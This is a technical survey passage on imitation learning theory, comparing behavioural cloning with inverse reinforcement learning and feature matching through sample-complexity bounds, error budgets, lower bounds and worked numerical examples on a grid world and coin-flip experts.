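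An action that stabilises one system can destabilise another. Suppose a car's distance x from the lane centre halves at each step without steering, and steering by u adds either u or −u, depending on how the steering is wired. An expert with normal wiring steers −x and one with reversed wiring steers x, so in both cases the next distance is −x/2. A learner that copies the wrong expert turns x into 1.5x, and after ten steps a deviation of one centimetre has grown to about 58 centimetres. If the demonstrations never leave the centre, the learner can't tell from them which wiring the car has.

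In this example the learner could avoid the problem by not steering. In Simchowitz and colleagues' construction, doing nothing would imitate the expert poorly, and any "simple" policy that imitates well on the expert's states destabilises one of the possible systems. A policy is simple if it reacts smoothly to the current state and any random noise it adds doesn't depend on the state. The result holds for every algorithm that learns such a policy from demonstrations alone, even if the algorithm knows the reward. This includes inverse reinforcement learning without access to the environment.

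Plain cloning works if the expert's data cover enough of the surrounding states. More complex policies also help, such as action chunking, where the learner commits to several actions at a time, and diffusion policies, which use a generative model to produce actions. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, ordinary cloning suffered significant compounding errors. A diffusion policy did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved it further. Random actions produced larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and random actions eventually beat all the learned policies. The system was built to be difficult, so these results are weak evidence about typical robots. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system can be unstable by itself, no method can rule out exponential growth in the error from demonstrations alone.

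Knowing the dynamics removes the problem, since the learner can restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. Feature matching benefits in the same way, because a learner that knows how the steering is wired can calculate that the wrong policy would take the car off the road and produce feature totals that don't match the expert's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that inverse reinforcement learning using the dynamics avoids exponential compounding as long as the true reward is in the assumed class and the demonstrations give good estimates of the feature totals.

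### What each method has to know

Feature matching needs either the transition probabilities or a good simulator, and a list of features whose weighted sum is the reward. It doesn't need the expert's actions if the features depend only on states, so a video of the expert's car can be enough even if it doesn't show the steering wheel.

Cloning requires the expert's actions and a small policy class that still contains the expert's policy. It doesn't require the dynamics or any reward features. Foster and colleagues' bound holds for any reward whose total is bounded, so the cloning guarantee still applies when the true reward depends on a feature the designer left out, but the guarantee for matching does not.

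Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare the two approaches when the goal is to reproduce the expert's whole distribution of runs. They favour inverse reinforcement learning when a few reward weights explain the expert but its policy is hard to write down directly, as in the grid with 64 weights and 16,384 cells. They favour cloning when the policy is simple and no reward in the assumed class would produce it. For example, it may be easier to copy a driver who brakes whenever the gap ahead falls below two seconds than to find a reward that explains the braking.

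## Errors from computation and from unknown dynamics

Feature matching needs a model of the environment, and most of the counts so far assume that the learner has an exact model and computes with it perfectly. In practice, a planner returns a policy that is only nearly optimal, a simulator only estimates that policy's feature totals, and the computation has to stop at some point. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner must also estimate them, which can take far more data than estimating the expert's feature totals.

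### The error budget

Syed and Schapire collect every error except unknown dynamics in one theorem. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each feature and runs for T rounds. In each round it finds a good policy for the current weights, computes that policy's feature totals, and shifts weight towards the features on which the policy compares worst with the expert. The final mixed policy picks one of the T policies with equal probability. With probability at least 1−δ it earns at least V(π_E) + v* − ε, provided that

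3ε′ + 2ε_H + ε_P + 2ε_F + 2ε_R/(1−γ) ≤ ε.

The truncation error ε_H and the representation error ε_R have the same meaning as before. The planning error ε_P is how much less a round's policy may earn than the best policy for that round's weights. The largest error in any of that policy's computed feature totals is ε_F. Whatever these leave over determines ε′, which sets the number of demonstrations through the formula given earlier, and also the number of rounds:

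T ≥ 9 ln k/(2(ε′(1−γ))²).

With perfect planning, each round's policy would beat the expert by at least v* under that round's weights, so the error from imperfect planning, ε_P, counts only once. The errors ε_F and ε_H count twice, as the sampling error does. They enter when the algorithm replaces the true totals with approximate ones, and again when the proof converts the result back. The representation error also counts twice, because a linear reward can differ from the true reward by up to ε_R at every step for both the expert and the learner.

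In the running example, with ε = 10, one possible budget is:

| Source of error | Allowed size | Multiplied by | Share of ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finite number of demonstrations | 1.67 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Finite number of rounds | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Recordings cut off after 530 steps (ε_H) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Approximate planning (ε_P) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Approximate feature totals (ε_F) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
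| Reward not exactly linear (ε_R) | 0.01 per step | 200 | 2 |
| Total | | | 10 |

The last four errors take up half of ε, so ε′ falls from 3.33 to 1.67. This quadruples the number of demonstrations, from 14,100 to 56,500, and the number of rounds, from about 17,000 to 67,000. If ε_R were 0.05, it alone would take up all of ε, and no number of demonstrations would be enough.

The theorem uses the same ε′ for demonstrations and rounds, but the proof also works with different values. A sampling error of 2.25, which counts twice, and an error of 0.5 from stopping early also add up to 5. The learner then needs only 31,000 demonstrations, but 750,000 rounds. This is worthwhile if the expert's time costs more than computing time.

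In a small MDP with known transitions, standard planning methods make ε_P almost zero, and solving a set of linear equations does the same for ε_F. With only a simulator, reducing ε_F requires simulated runs, though no more data from the expert. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 380,000 runs per round, or 26 billion altogether, are enough to keep all 64 totals within 0.5 in each of the 67,000 rounds. This is more than necessary, because errors in different rounds partly cancel.

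### Why the rounds converge

In each round of Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, the weights are the expert's estimated feature expectations minus those of the current mixture. Let t be the length of this difference, and suppose that some mixed policy attains the estimate. The planner finds the best policy for these weights, so the new policy's feature expectations lie at least as far along the direction of the weights as the estimate does, though they may also lie far to one side. The algorithm then moves to the point nearest the estimate on the line from the current mixture to the new policy.

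The least progress happens when the new policy is exactly level with the estimate but a distance D to the side. The geometry is then a right triangle with sides t and D, and the distance falls from t to

t × D/√(D² + t²).

Since every feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), D is at most √k/(1−γ), which is 800 in the running example. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 lemma has k/(1−γ) instead, which is 6,400. That limit is valid but unnecessarily loose, and would make the number of rounds grow like k² ln k and reach 17 million. The last step of their proof uses the tighter √k/(1−γ).

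They then assume that every round makes as little progress as the slowest one. With half of ε set aside for sampling error, the target distance is 5. Near that distance, a round is guaranteed to remove only about 0.002% of the remaining distance, and getting from 800 to 5 at this rate takes 260,000 rounds. This calculation produces the k ln k growth.

The logarithm can be avoided because the distance t shrinks faster in earlier rounds. The formula above implies that 1/t² grows by at least 1/D² in every round, so after n rounds the distance is at most D/√n, and (800/5)² = 25,600 rounds are enough. In the grid, the totals are never negative and add up to 100, so D is at most 141 and 800 rounds are enough.

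Even this is pessimistic. Abbeel and Ng plotted the distance over 30 rounds on their grid, averaged over 40 runs, with the expert's totals known exactly. Every plotted distance was at most 4 discounted steps, so the target of 5 is easy to meet there. The projection algorithm converged slightly faster than their other version, which solves a quadratic program in every round.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm updates the feature weights by multiplication rather than addition. Every feature starts with a weight of 1/k. If the learner keeps falling short on one feature, that feature's weight grows by a roughly constant factor each round until it dominates the reward given to the planner. The number of rounds needed to grow from 1/k to nearly 1 is proportional to ln k, so going from 64 features to 640 raises it by only 55%.

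The constant in their formula for T appears to be too small, however. The algorithm multiplies the difference between the learner's and the expert's totals by (1−γ)/4 and shifts the result to lie between 0 and 1. Converting back to the original scale multiplies any error by 4/(1−γ), but the constant 9/2 accounts only for 1/(1−γ). With the missing factor of 4 included, the standard bound for multiplicative weights requires 16 times as many rounds, about 270,000 instead of 17,000. A more careful analysis would remove part of this increase. The advantage over the projection algorithm is therefore clear for very large k, but not for k = 64.

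A mixture of thousands of policies is awkward to store, but the learner can reduce any mixture to at most k + 1 policies (65 when k = 64) without changing its feature totals. This limit, mentioned earlier, follows from Carathéodory's theorem on weighted averages of points in k dimensions.

### Learning the dynamics from the expert's runs

Abbeel and Ng's grid has 16,384 cells, but the learner uses demonstrations only to estimate 64 feature totals. It computes the corresponding totals for any candidate policy from the transition probabilities, so adding cells increases the computation but not the number of demonstrations needed.

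Syed and Schapire sketch a method for a learner that has no model and can't explore. The learner estimates transition probabilities by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state in the expert's runs, so it needs a record of the expert's actions as well as the states. These estimates are reliable only for actions that the expert took often in a given state. For all others, the learner's model pessimistically sends the agent to an artificial "dead state". The expert's policy still does well in this model because it rarely takes those actions, so a policy about as good as the expert's is still available to the learner.

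The number of demonstrations needed is then of order

|S|³|A|/(8ε³) · ln(|S|³|A|/(δε)) + |S||A| · ln(2|S||A|/δ),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The formula omits constant factors and contains no explicit horizon, so it gives only a rough idea of the cost. For the grid, with four actions and ε = 10, it comes to about 70 billion demonstrations. Halving the width of the cells would quadruple the number of states and raise this figure more than 64-fold. With a known model and the same 64 regions, 1,570 would still be enough.

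Much of the need for data comes from assuming that any action in any state might lead to any other state, and that the dynamics in different states are unrelated. In the grid, a move leads only to neighbouring cells and works the same way almost everywhere. A designer who knew this would only need to estimate how often moves fail.

Relying on the expert's runs also limits how far the learner can improve on the expert. A policy that gains v* on every feature may need actions the expert never took, and the demonstrations contain no information about where those actions lead.

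### Linear MDPs and exploration

If the learner can act in the environment, it can collect the missing information itself. Theorists separately count these interactions, which require neither the expert nor a reward signal.

To avoid a count that grows with the number of states, the learner needs some structure that carries over from one state to another. A linear MDP has d known features φ(s,a) of state-action pairs such that both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

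R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) and P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·m(s′),

where the vector w and the vectors m(s′), one for each possible next state, are unknown. If V(s′) is the value of the next state, its expected value after action a in state s is then φ(s,a)·θ, where θ is the sum of V(s′)m(s′) over all next states. For a given V, the learner has to estimate only the d numbers in θ, which it can do by ordinary regression, however many states there are.

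This is a much stronger assumption than a linear reward. In the grid, the reward is linear in the 64 region features, but the transitions are not linear even if each region has a separate feature for each action. A given move has the same features from every cell in a region, but it always stays inside the region when made from the middle and may leave it when made from the edge. Any finite MDP becomes linear with one feature for each state-action pair, but the grid would then need 65,536 features.

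Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024), in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions*, gave separate counts for the two kinds of data. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, they are

d ln d/((1−γ)²ε²) demonstrations and d³/((1−γ)⁸ε⁴) interactions.

An earlier bound grew like 1/ε⁵ and required that all directions in feature space be covered by every policy the algorithm tried. Deterministic policies easily break that condition, for example when each state-action pair has its own feature.

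The separation comes from a simple identity. In round t the algorithm chooses weights w_t and a policy with feature totals μ_t. Under the true weights w, the policy's shortfall is

w·(μ_E − μ_t) = w_t·(μ_E − μ_t) + (w − w_t)·(μ_E − μ_t).

The term containing only w_t is the learner's shortfall under a reward that the algorithm chose and therefore knows. Making it small is a reinforcement learning problem with unknown dynamics and a reward that changes each round, so the algorithm must interact with the environment. The term containing w − w_t is the learner's shortfall under the true weights minus its shortfall under w_t. The algorithm keeps the average of this term small by moving w_t in each round towards the features that the learner lacks. This update requires an estimate of μ_E, which is the only use of the demonstrations.

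The fourth power of ε comes from how Viano and colleagues' algorithm collects data. It changes its policy only after a large batch of runs with the old one, and its total shortfall over K runs grows like K^(3/4). The average shortfall is then of order 1/K^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many runs. For tasks with a fixed number of steps H, their improved method chooses the new weights before it updates the policy. Its total shortfall grows only like √K, which reduces the number of interactions to order H⁴d³/ε².

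They also tested the discounted version on a continuous grid, with an expert that took a random action half the time. With one demonstration, their algorithm matched the expert's return, and all the methods that interacted with the environment did better than behavioural cloning. With two demonstrations, only their algorithm and one other method still did better than cloning.

### From 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε²

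Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, brought the discounted case down to 1/ε² as well. Their Theorem 9 requires, up to constants and logarithms,

W²/((1−γ)²ε²) expert samples and d³ ln|A|/((1−γ)^4.5 ε²) interactions,

where W is the largest 2-norm that the reward weights can have.

Their algorithm treats unfamiliar actions in the opposite way from Syed and Schapire's sketch. Where the learner has little data, the model includes a chance of moving to an artificial "heaven" state, which gives the maximum reward forever. The planner therefore favors unfamiliar actions, the learner tries them, and the new data replace the optimistic guess. Optimism is safe here because the learner can check its guesses, whereas Syed and Schapire have to be pessimistic because their learner has only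 old recordings. The heaven state also keeps the estimated values from growing without limit, a problem that had been an obstacle to using simpler exploration bonuses with discounting.

With d = 64, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, and without constants and logarithms, the 2024 formula gives 260 quadrillion interactions and the 2025 formula 2.6 trillion. Theorem 9 is looser than it needs to be. The paper's main planning result has a sum of two terms in place of the single product, and inserting it directly gives

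(d³/(1−γ)³ + d ln|A|/(1−γ)^4.5)/ε²,

or about 3.5 billion runs with four actions, each averaging 100 steps. Moulin and colleagues made no attempt to optimise these factors and expect that others can reduce them.

This theorem also uses a different kind of expert sample, a single feature vector recorded at a random time, with earlier times more likely, as in the random stopping method described above. The sample count no longer includes the factor d because the proof treats the error in the expert's feature averages as one vector, much as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do, instead of bounding each feature separately.

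If we use the constants from the two proofs and reserve half of ε for errors in the expert data, the 2024 theorem requires 1.5 million demonstrations for d = 64 and 19 million for d = 640. The 2025 theorem requires 690,000 samples for both values of d if W = 1 and the feature vectors have length at most 1. The earlier worst-case variance bound covers the same rewards and allows for the same doubling of the estimation error, but requires only 3,500 runs, so most of the 690,000 comes from loose constants.

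More expert data cannot always replace interactions. Moulin and colleagues prove this using a world with two states, a good one with reward 1 per step and a bad one with reward 0. Suppose most actions in the good state lead to the bad state with probability 0.01, but one special action does so with probability 0.005. Every action in the bad state leads back with probability 0.01. For γ = 0.99 and a start in the good state, an expert that always takes the special action earns about 80, and a learner that never takes it earns about 67.

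Even unlimited recordings of the expert's states show only how much time it spends in each state, not which action keeps it there, so the learner has to try the actions itself. In 1,000 tries, the special action leads to about 5 exits and any other action to about 10, a difference that chance can easily hide. In general, the learner needs at least on the order of d/((1−γ)²ε²) runs, even if it knows the expert's feature totals exactly. For d = 64 and ε = 10 that is about 6,400, far below the upper bound of 3.5 billion. If the recordings include actions, this argument no longer applies, and behavioural cloning can succeed without any interaction.

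### Learned models and regularised objectives

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) drops the linear structure and lets the designer supply a class of possible rewards and a class of possible transition models. The learner fits a model to its own runs and plans optimistically with it. For total rewards between 0 and 1, the leading terms are of order σ_E² ln N_R/ε² for demonstrations and σ² d_E ln N_P/ε² for interactions. N_R and N_P measure the sizes of the reward and model classes, σ_E² and σ² are the largest variances of the return under the expert's policy and under the learner's, and d_E measures how hard the dynamics are to explore. The interaction count has further terms, one of which stays at 1/ε² even when the variance is zero. A more complicated environment requires more interactions, and a vaguer idea of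 the reward requires more demonstrations. If the reward class contains only one reward, the task is ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

For a linear reward with k features, ln N_R grows roughly in proportion to k, because the class contains a k-dimensional region of weight vectors. If the weights have a bounded 1-norm, the earlier argument about corners reduces this to ln k for the demonstrations.

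Li and colleagues also tested a neural-network version of their method on three simulated robots, with 64 demonstrations for each. The largest difference was on a humanoid, where their method scored 5,816 and the expert 5,885, compared with 343 for behavioural cloning and 2,014 for the best of the other methods that interact with the environment. On a simpler two-legged walker, one of those other methods scored slightly higher than theirs. Each figure is an average over three random seeds. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks trained this way, but the humanoid result suggests that learning a model can be very useful when the dynamics are hard.

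Two papers from 2026 report better rates or broader settings, but for objectives other than the performance gap. The method in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only on the order of 1/ε demonstrations and 1/ε interactions, even for experts that act at random. Its objective penalizes both departures from a reference policy and large rewards, and the rate holds when the strengths of both penalties are fixed. A policy can do well on this objective and still earn noticeably less than the expert, because it gives up some reward to stay near the reference policy. Weakening the penalties brings the objective closer to the performance gap but also removes the curvature that produces the faster rate. Zhou and colleagues note that their result does not contradict the lower bounds for ordinary imitation.

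Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study a general problem that includes imitation as a special case. In that case, the learner receives the expert's exact occupancy measure and minimises the squared distance between that measure and its own. In linear MDPs with a fixed number of steps, about 1/ε² interactions bring the objective within ε of its best value, apart from an error that depends on the policy class. They don't bound the number of demonstrations, because the expert's occupancy measure is part of the input. The performance gap is proportional to the distance, not its square, so cutting the gap to a tenth means cutting the objective to a hundredth. At the stated rate, that takes 10,000 times as many interactions, which is growth with the inverse fourth power of the gap.

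## Whether fewer demonstrations could suffice

A better proof or algorithm might lower the sufficient counts given so far, but not by much if the guarantee must cover every expert and every allowed weight vector. When the expert acts at random, any learner can need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, even in a world with a single feature.

### A biased coin

At the first step the expert goes left or right, and it stays on that side for the rest of the run. The only feature equals 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so with γ = 0.99 a run's discounted total is 100 or 0. The expert either goes left with probability 0.6 and has a true weight of 1, or goes left with probability 0.4 and has a true weight of −1. The learner knows all this except which of the two experts it is watching.

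Suppose the learner goes left with probability p. With the first expert, the learner earns 100p and the expert earns 60, so the learner needs p ≥ 0.5 to come within ε = 10. With the second, the learner earns −100p and the expert earns −40, so the learner needs p ≤ 0.5. If the two experts' probabilities of going left are slightly further apart, no p satisfies both conditions, and a learner that meets the guarantee must determine which expert it has.

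No test does better against both experts than checking which side the expert chose more often. With 65 demonstrations this test is wrong about 5% of the time, so every method needs about 65 demonstrations in this example when ε = 10 and δ = 0.05. For ε = 5 the two experts have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and telling them apart takes about 270 demonstrations. For ε = 1 it takes about 6,800.

The minimum also rises with the number of features. Suppose the expert's first action consists of 64 left-or-right choices, each made with its own coin and each setting one feature. A policy that is good enough for every weight vector has to be right about all 64 coins at once. For that to happen in 95% of batches, the chance of getting any one coin wrong can be only about 0.0008, which takes about 240 demonstrations. The shorter formula gave 1,570, so in the worst case it is at most about 6.5 times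 too high. A factor of four comes from reserving half of ε for the learner's mismatch with its estimate, which is unnecessary here because the learner can reproduce any observed frequencies exactly.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a general lower bound of the same kind, using three states, two actions, two possible experts and two possible rewards. The bound applies even to learners that can question the expert during training.

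The example depends on an expert that randomises and is therefore not optimal, since the first expert could earn 100 by always going left. Assuming only that the expert chooses the better side more often than the worse one doesn't help, because both experts already do. If the learner knew that the expert was optimal, one demonstration would reveal the better side.

### Experts that never act at random

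If the expert is deterministic, the learner is uncertain only about what the expert does in situations missing from the demonstrations. Suppose a fifth of runs start in a side room, and in all other runs the agent's actions make no difference. In the side room the expert always turns the same way, and only that way leads to a reward of 1 per step. If no demonstration starts there, the learner has to guess which way to turn. Whatever probability it gives to each direction, it loses at least 10 in expected reward compared with one of the two possible experts.

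All m demonstrations miss the side room with probability 0.8^m, and the learner then fails at least half the time against one of the experts. Its overall probability of failure against that expert is therefore at least 0.8^m/2, and keeping this below 5% takes at least 11 demonstrations. For smaller ε, the side room in the corresponding example comes up less often, so the learner needs more demonstrations.

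| ε | Minimum, expert flips a coin | Minimum, expert is deterministic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 65 | 11 |
| 5 | 270 | 22 |
| 1 | 6,800 | 114 |

Halving ε now only doubles the number of demonstrations needed. Behavioural cloning achieves this rate when its policy class is small and contains the expert's policy, as in the last column of the earlier cloning table. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. In tasks of H steps, the expected loss after m demonstrations can be at least a constant times H/m, even if the learner knows the dynamics, can question the expert and could recover from its mistakes with little loss.

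The faster rate requires the learner to see and use the expert's actions. Suppose the coin world has two levers, one that sends the expert left with probability 0.6 and another that does so with probability 0.4, and the expert always pulls the same one. A learner that sees which lever the expert pulls needs one demonstration, while a learner that sees only the feature totals still needs about 65.

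Moulin and colleagues prove that any learner that sees only the expert's features needs on the order of W²/((1−γ)²ε²) samples, even if it can explore the environment. Here W is the limit on the 2-norm of the weights. With W = 1 and the numbers from the running example, this expression equals 100. Their upper bound matches it up to constants and logarithmic factors.

Li and colleagues compare how the known upper bounds for cloning and for matching grow as ε shrinks:

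| Expert | Dynamics | Cloning | Matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Random | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Random | Deterministic | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Deterministic | Random | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| Deterministic | Deterministic | 1/ε | 1/ε |

The methods differ only in the third row, which is the case of the levers and also of the grid with its random moves. (In the last row, one demonstration is enough if every run starts in the same state, as Li and colleagues assume.)

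### Fast rates with entropy regularisation

The 2026 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proves a rate of 1/m for a form of feature matching, even when the expert acts at random. The rate applies to different measures of error from the one in the coin example, so the two results don't conflict.

The method uses entropy, which measures how random a choice is. If the possible actions have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is 0 when one action is certain and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when two actions are equally likely. Entropy regularisation adds β times the entropy of every choice to the reward, where the designer sets β > 0. The best policy for this combined reward always acts somewhat at random. Between two actions whose rewards differ by θ, it takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ/β)), which is 0.6 for β = 1 and θ = 0.405.

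The learner assumes a linear reward with weights θ and minimises the loss

L(θ) = J*(θ) − θ·μ̂_E,

where J*(θ) is the best achievable value of the combined objective and μ̂_E is the average of the demonstrated feature totals. The slope of this loss is the feature totals of the best policy for θ minus μ̂_E. At the minimum, unless it lies on the boundary of the allowed weights, the slope is zero and the policy matches the demonstrations.

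Regularisation also leaves w = 0 with only one optimal policy, which chooses all actions with equal probability. Zero weights are therefore no longer consistent with every expert, only with one that follows this policy.

Suppose first that the expert's policy is the best one for some true weights. By Theorem 4.4 of the paper, once m is large enough, two errors are at most of order 1/m with probability at least 1−δ. One is the squared error in the weights, measured as described below. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's runs and the learner's, which is the average over the expert's runs of log(p/q), where p and q are the run's probabilities under the expert's and the learner's policies. It is zero only if the two policies produce the same distribution of runs.

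### Curvature and effective dimension

In the proof, the loss is bowl-shaped, and with unlimited data its minimum would be at the true weights. Errors in the demonstrated feature totals change the slope of the loss, which moves the minimum by roughly the change in slope divided by the curvature. The same errors can therefore move the minimum much further when the curvature is small.

If an expert goes left with probability 0.6, β = 1, and the feature total is 1 for left and 0 for right, the curvature is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. After m = 100 demonstrations, the observed frequency of going left is typically off by 0.049, which shifts the estimate of θ by about 0.049/0.24 ≈ 0.20. The theorem multiplies the squared error in θ by the curvature, which gives 0.24 × 0.20² ≈ 0.01, or about 1/m.

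| Demonstrations | Typical error in the probability of going left | Squared weight error × curvature | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 400 | 0.024 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 |
| 10,000 | 0.0049 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

The last two columns fall like 1/m because they are squares of errors that fall like 1/√m. The performance gap depends on the second column. If going left is worth 100, the learner typically gains or loses 4.9 after 100 demonstrations, and it takes 10,000 demonstrations to reduce this to 0.49. The bound that converts a divergence into a performance gap therefore contains a square root, and the coin example shows that this square root cannot be removed for random experts.

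With several features, the curvature becomes a matrix H, the Hessian of the loss. The main term in the theorem is d* ln(1/δ)/m, where the effective dimension d* is the trace of ΣH⁻¹ and Σ is the covariance matrix of the expert's feature totals. Thus d* measures the noise in each direction relative to the curvature in that direction. For the coin, d* = 0.24/0.24 = 1. If the dynamics are deterministic and the expert's policy is optimal for some weights in the class, d* equals β times the number of features.

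Random dynamics add noise without adding curvature. Suppose the environment adds either 0 or 10 to the coin's feature total, with equal probability and regardless of what the expert does. The variance rises from 0.24 to 25.24 while the curvature stays at 0.24, so d* rises from 1 to about 105, and the number of demonstrations the bound requires rises with it. A learner that fitted the expert's choices directly would be unaffected, because the noise is independent of those choices.

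### How many demonstrations the theorem needs before it applies

The curvature changes with θ, so the calculation is reliable only near the bottom of the bowl. The theorem therefore requires m to be at least of order

(A ln(1/δ)/(βλ)) × max(A d*/β, B),

where λ is the smallest curvature in any direction, B is the greatest length of a run's vector of feature totals, and A limits how far the choices made in one run can move those totals from the policy's average. With that many demonstrations, the estimate lands in a region where the curvature is within a factor of e ≈ 2.7 of its value at the bottom.

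Ignoring constant factors, this comes to about 12 demonstrations for the coin with probability 0.6 and about 300 for an expert that goes left 99% of the time, where the curvature is only 0.0099. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give a version without a minimum, but its bounds contain extra factors that grow with the size of the allowed weights divided by β.

λ must also be positive, so that the bowl has no flat direction. Along a flat direction, different weights lead to exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The grid with 64 regions fails this condition. Exactly one feature equals 1 at every step, so adding the same number to all 64 weights adds the same amount to every run's total reward and doesn't change which policy is best. Listing a feature twice has a similar effect. The paper's remedy is to ignore the flat directions, which in the grid leaves 63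 dimensions in which the learner can still recover the weights.

### Experts outside the model

Theorem 4.4 also covers experts whose policy is not optimal for any allowed weights. The estimated weights then approach those of the best-fitting policy in the model. The estimated policy's divergence from the expert is at most on the order of the best-fitting policy's divergence plus a term that shrinks like 1/m.

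Suppose an expert driver flips a fair coin to pick the left or right lane at the first of ten steps, then never changes lane. The only feature is 1 in the left lane and 0 in the right, and drivers can change lanes at any step without penalty. Every policy in the model chooses a lane independently at each step, and the best fit is a fair coin each time. Each of the expert's two possible runs has probability 1/2 under the expert and 1/1,024 under this policy, so the divergence is ln 512 ≈ 6.2, and more demonstrations won't reduce it. Yet the expert and the policy both spend an average of five steps in the left lane, so the performance gap is zero for every weight on the feature.

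Deterministic experts are always outside the model when there is a choice of actions, because the regularised policies give every action some probability. If an expert always goes left and the weight on left cannot exceed 1, the learner with β = 1 goes left only 73% of the time, however many demonstrations it has. With β = 0.1 it goes left 99.995% of the time, but the objective becomes almost flat. Ignoring constants, the minimum number of demonstrations rises from about 15 to about 66,000, even though a single demonstration contains everything there is to learn. With continuous actions, the divergence from a deterministic expert is infinite, which makes that part of the theorem uninformative.

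An alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the demonstrated actions most probable. The paper's guarantee for this method has no minimum sample size. However, if the expert is outside the model, the guarantee depends on the largest ratio of a run's probability under the expert to its probability under the best-fitting policy. This ratio can be infinite even when the divergence is finite.

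### A lower bound for the weights

Theorem 4.5 shows that the rate for the weights cannot be improved much. Even if the learner already knows that the true weights lie in an arbitrarily small region, for every estimation method and all sufficiently large m, some weights in that region lead to a squared error of at least cβk/m with probability at least 1/2. The proof uses at least 8^k candidate weight vectors that are so close together that no method can reliably tell them apart from m demonstrations. Its constant c is about 1/6,900, so the theorem establishes how the error scales but gives a very weak lower bound for any particular m.

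This agrees with Theorem 4.4, up to logarithms, when d* = βk, which requires deterministic dynamics and an expert inside the model. In the example with environmental noise, the noise makes the upper bound about 105 times larger but doesn't change the lower bound.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could close this gap, since its effective dimension does not grow with environmental noise. But with random dynamics its loss is no longer convex and may have several local minima, so finding the best weights can be hard. It is not known whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and fast enough to be practical in that case.

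### How the minimum depends on variance

An expert whose total reward hardly varies should be easier to learn from, and lower bounds can reflect this. Li and colleagues scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and define σ² as its largest variance under any policy and any reward in their classes. They construct tasks in which the variance of the expert's total reward is between σ²/2 and σ². In those tasks, any method that succeeds at least half the time needs on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations, whether or not it can interact with the environment.

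In this construction, each run starts in a random state. The first action determines how likely the agent is to stay in that state rather than fall into a failure state with no reward. Nothing changes after that, so one early event decides the whole run, as in the coin world. The theorem applies only when ε is below about half a percent of the maximum total reward, so it doesn't cover the running example, where ε is a tenth of the maximum.

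Li and colleagues' upper bound also contains the logarithm of the size of the reward class, and they suspect that this factor is hard to remove for general classes. For the linear rewards used here, the 64-coin example shows that some dependence on ln k is unavoidable if one policy has to work for all the weights.

The theorem also gives a lower bound on the number of interactions, but the bound's leading term shrinks like e^(−m) as the number of demonstrations, m, grows. At 20 demonstrations this factor is about two in a billion, so the bound is informative mainly for learners with very few demonstrations compared with the complexity of the dynamics.

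Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound that depends on V_act, the variance from the expert's own choices. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step and any limit σ² on V_act between H and H², there is a task on which every method given m demonstrations loses at least a constant times √(σ²/m) with probability at least 1/8. The number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss below ε therefore grows like H²/ε² if one early choice decides the run, but it can grow only like H/ε² if the expert makes many small choices whose effects cancel.

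### One feature for every state and action

A designer who knows nothing about the reward can give every state-action pair its own feature. The guarantee then covers any reward, but the number of demonstrations needed depends on |S|, the number of states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* derives the rates for this case in tasks of H steps. The table shows these rates for a 100-step version of the grid with a deterministic expert, omitting constants.

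| What the learner knows | Order of demonstrations | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamics unknown, necessary and sufficient | \|S\|H²/ε | 16 million | 160 million |
| Dynamics known, sufficient | smaller of \|S\|H^1.5/ε and \|S\|H²/ε² | 1.6 million | 16 million |
| Dynamics known, necessary | \|S\|H/ε | 160,000 | 1.6 million |

These figures are far above 1,570 because the learner must handle rewards and expert policies that can differ in every cell and at every step. Knowing the dynamics cuts the number by a factor of at least √H, which is 10 here. The follow-up paper, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), uses tasks with only three states to show that the exponent of 1.5 on H cannot be reduced in general.

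MIMIC-MD, the algorithm behind the second row, copies the expert's action in states that appear in the demonstrations and uses feature matching only to choose actions in the remaining states. Plain feature matching wastes information about a deterministic expert. Suppose a run starts in one of 100 equally likely rooms, with two possible actions in each, and the learner knows how likely each room is. In 200 demonstrations, each room comes up twice on average. If a room comes up only once, copying the recorded action matches the expert exactly there, but a learner that minimises the 2-norm mismatch takes that action with probability only 0.75. It gives the other action some probability because this brings the expected frequency of the recorded action closer to its frequency in the demonstrations.

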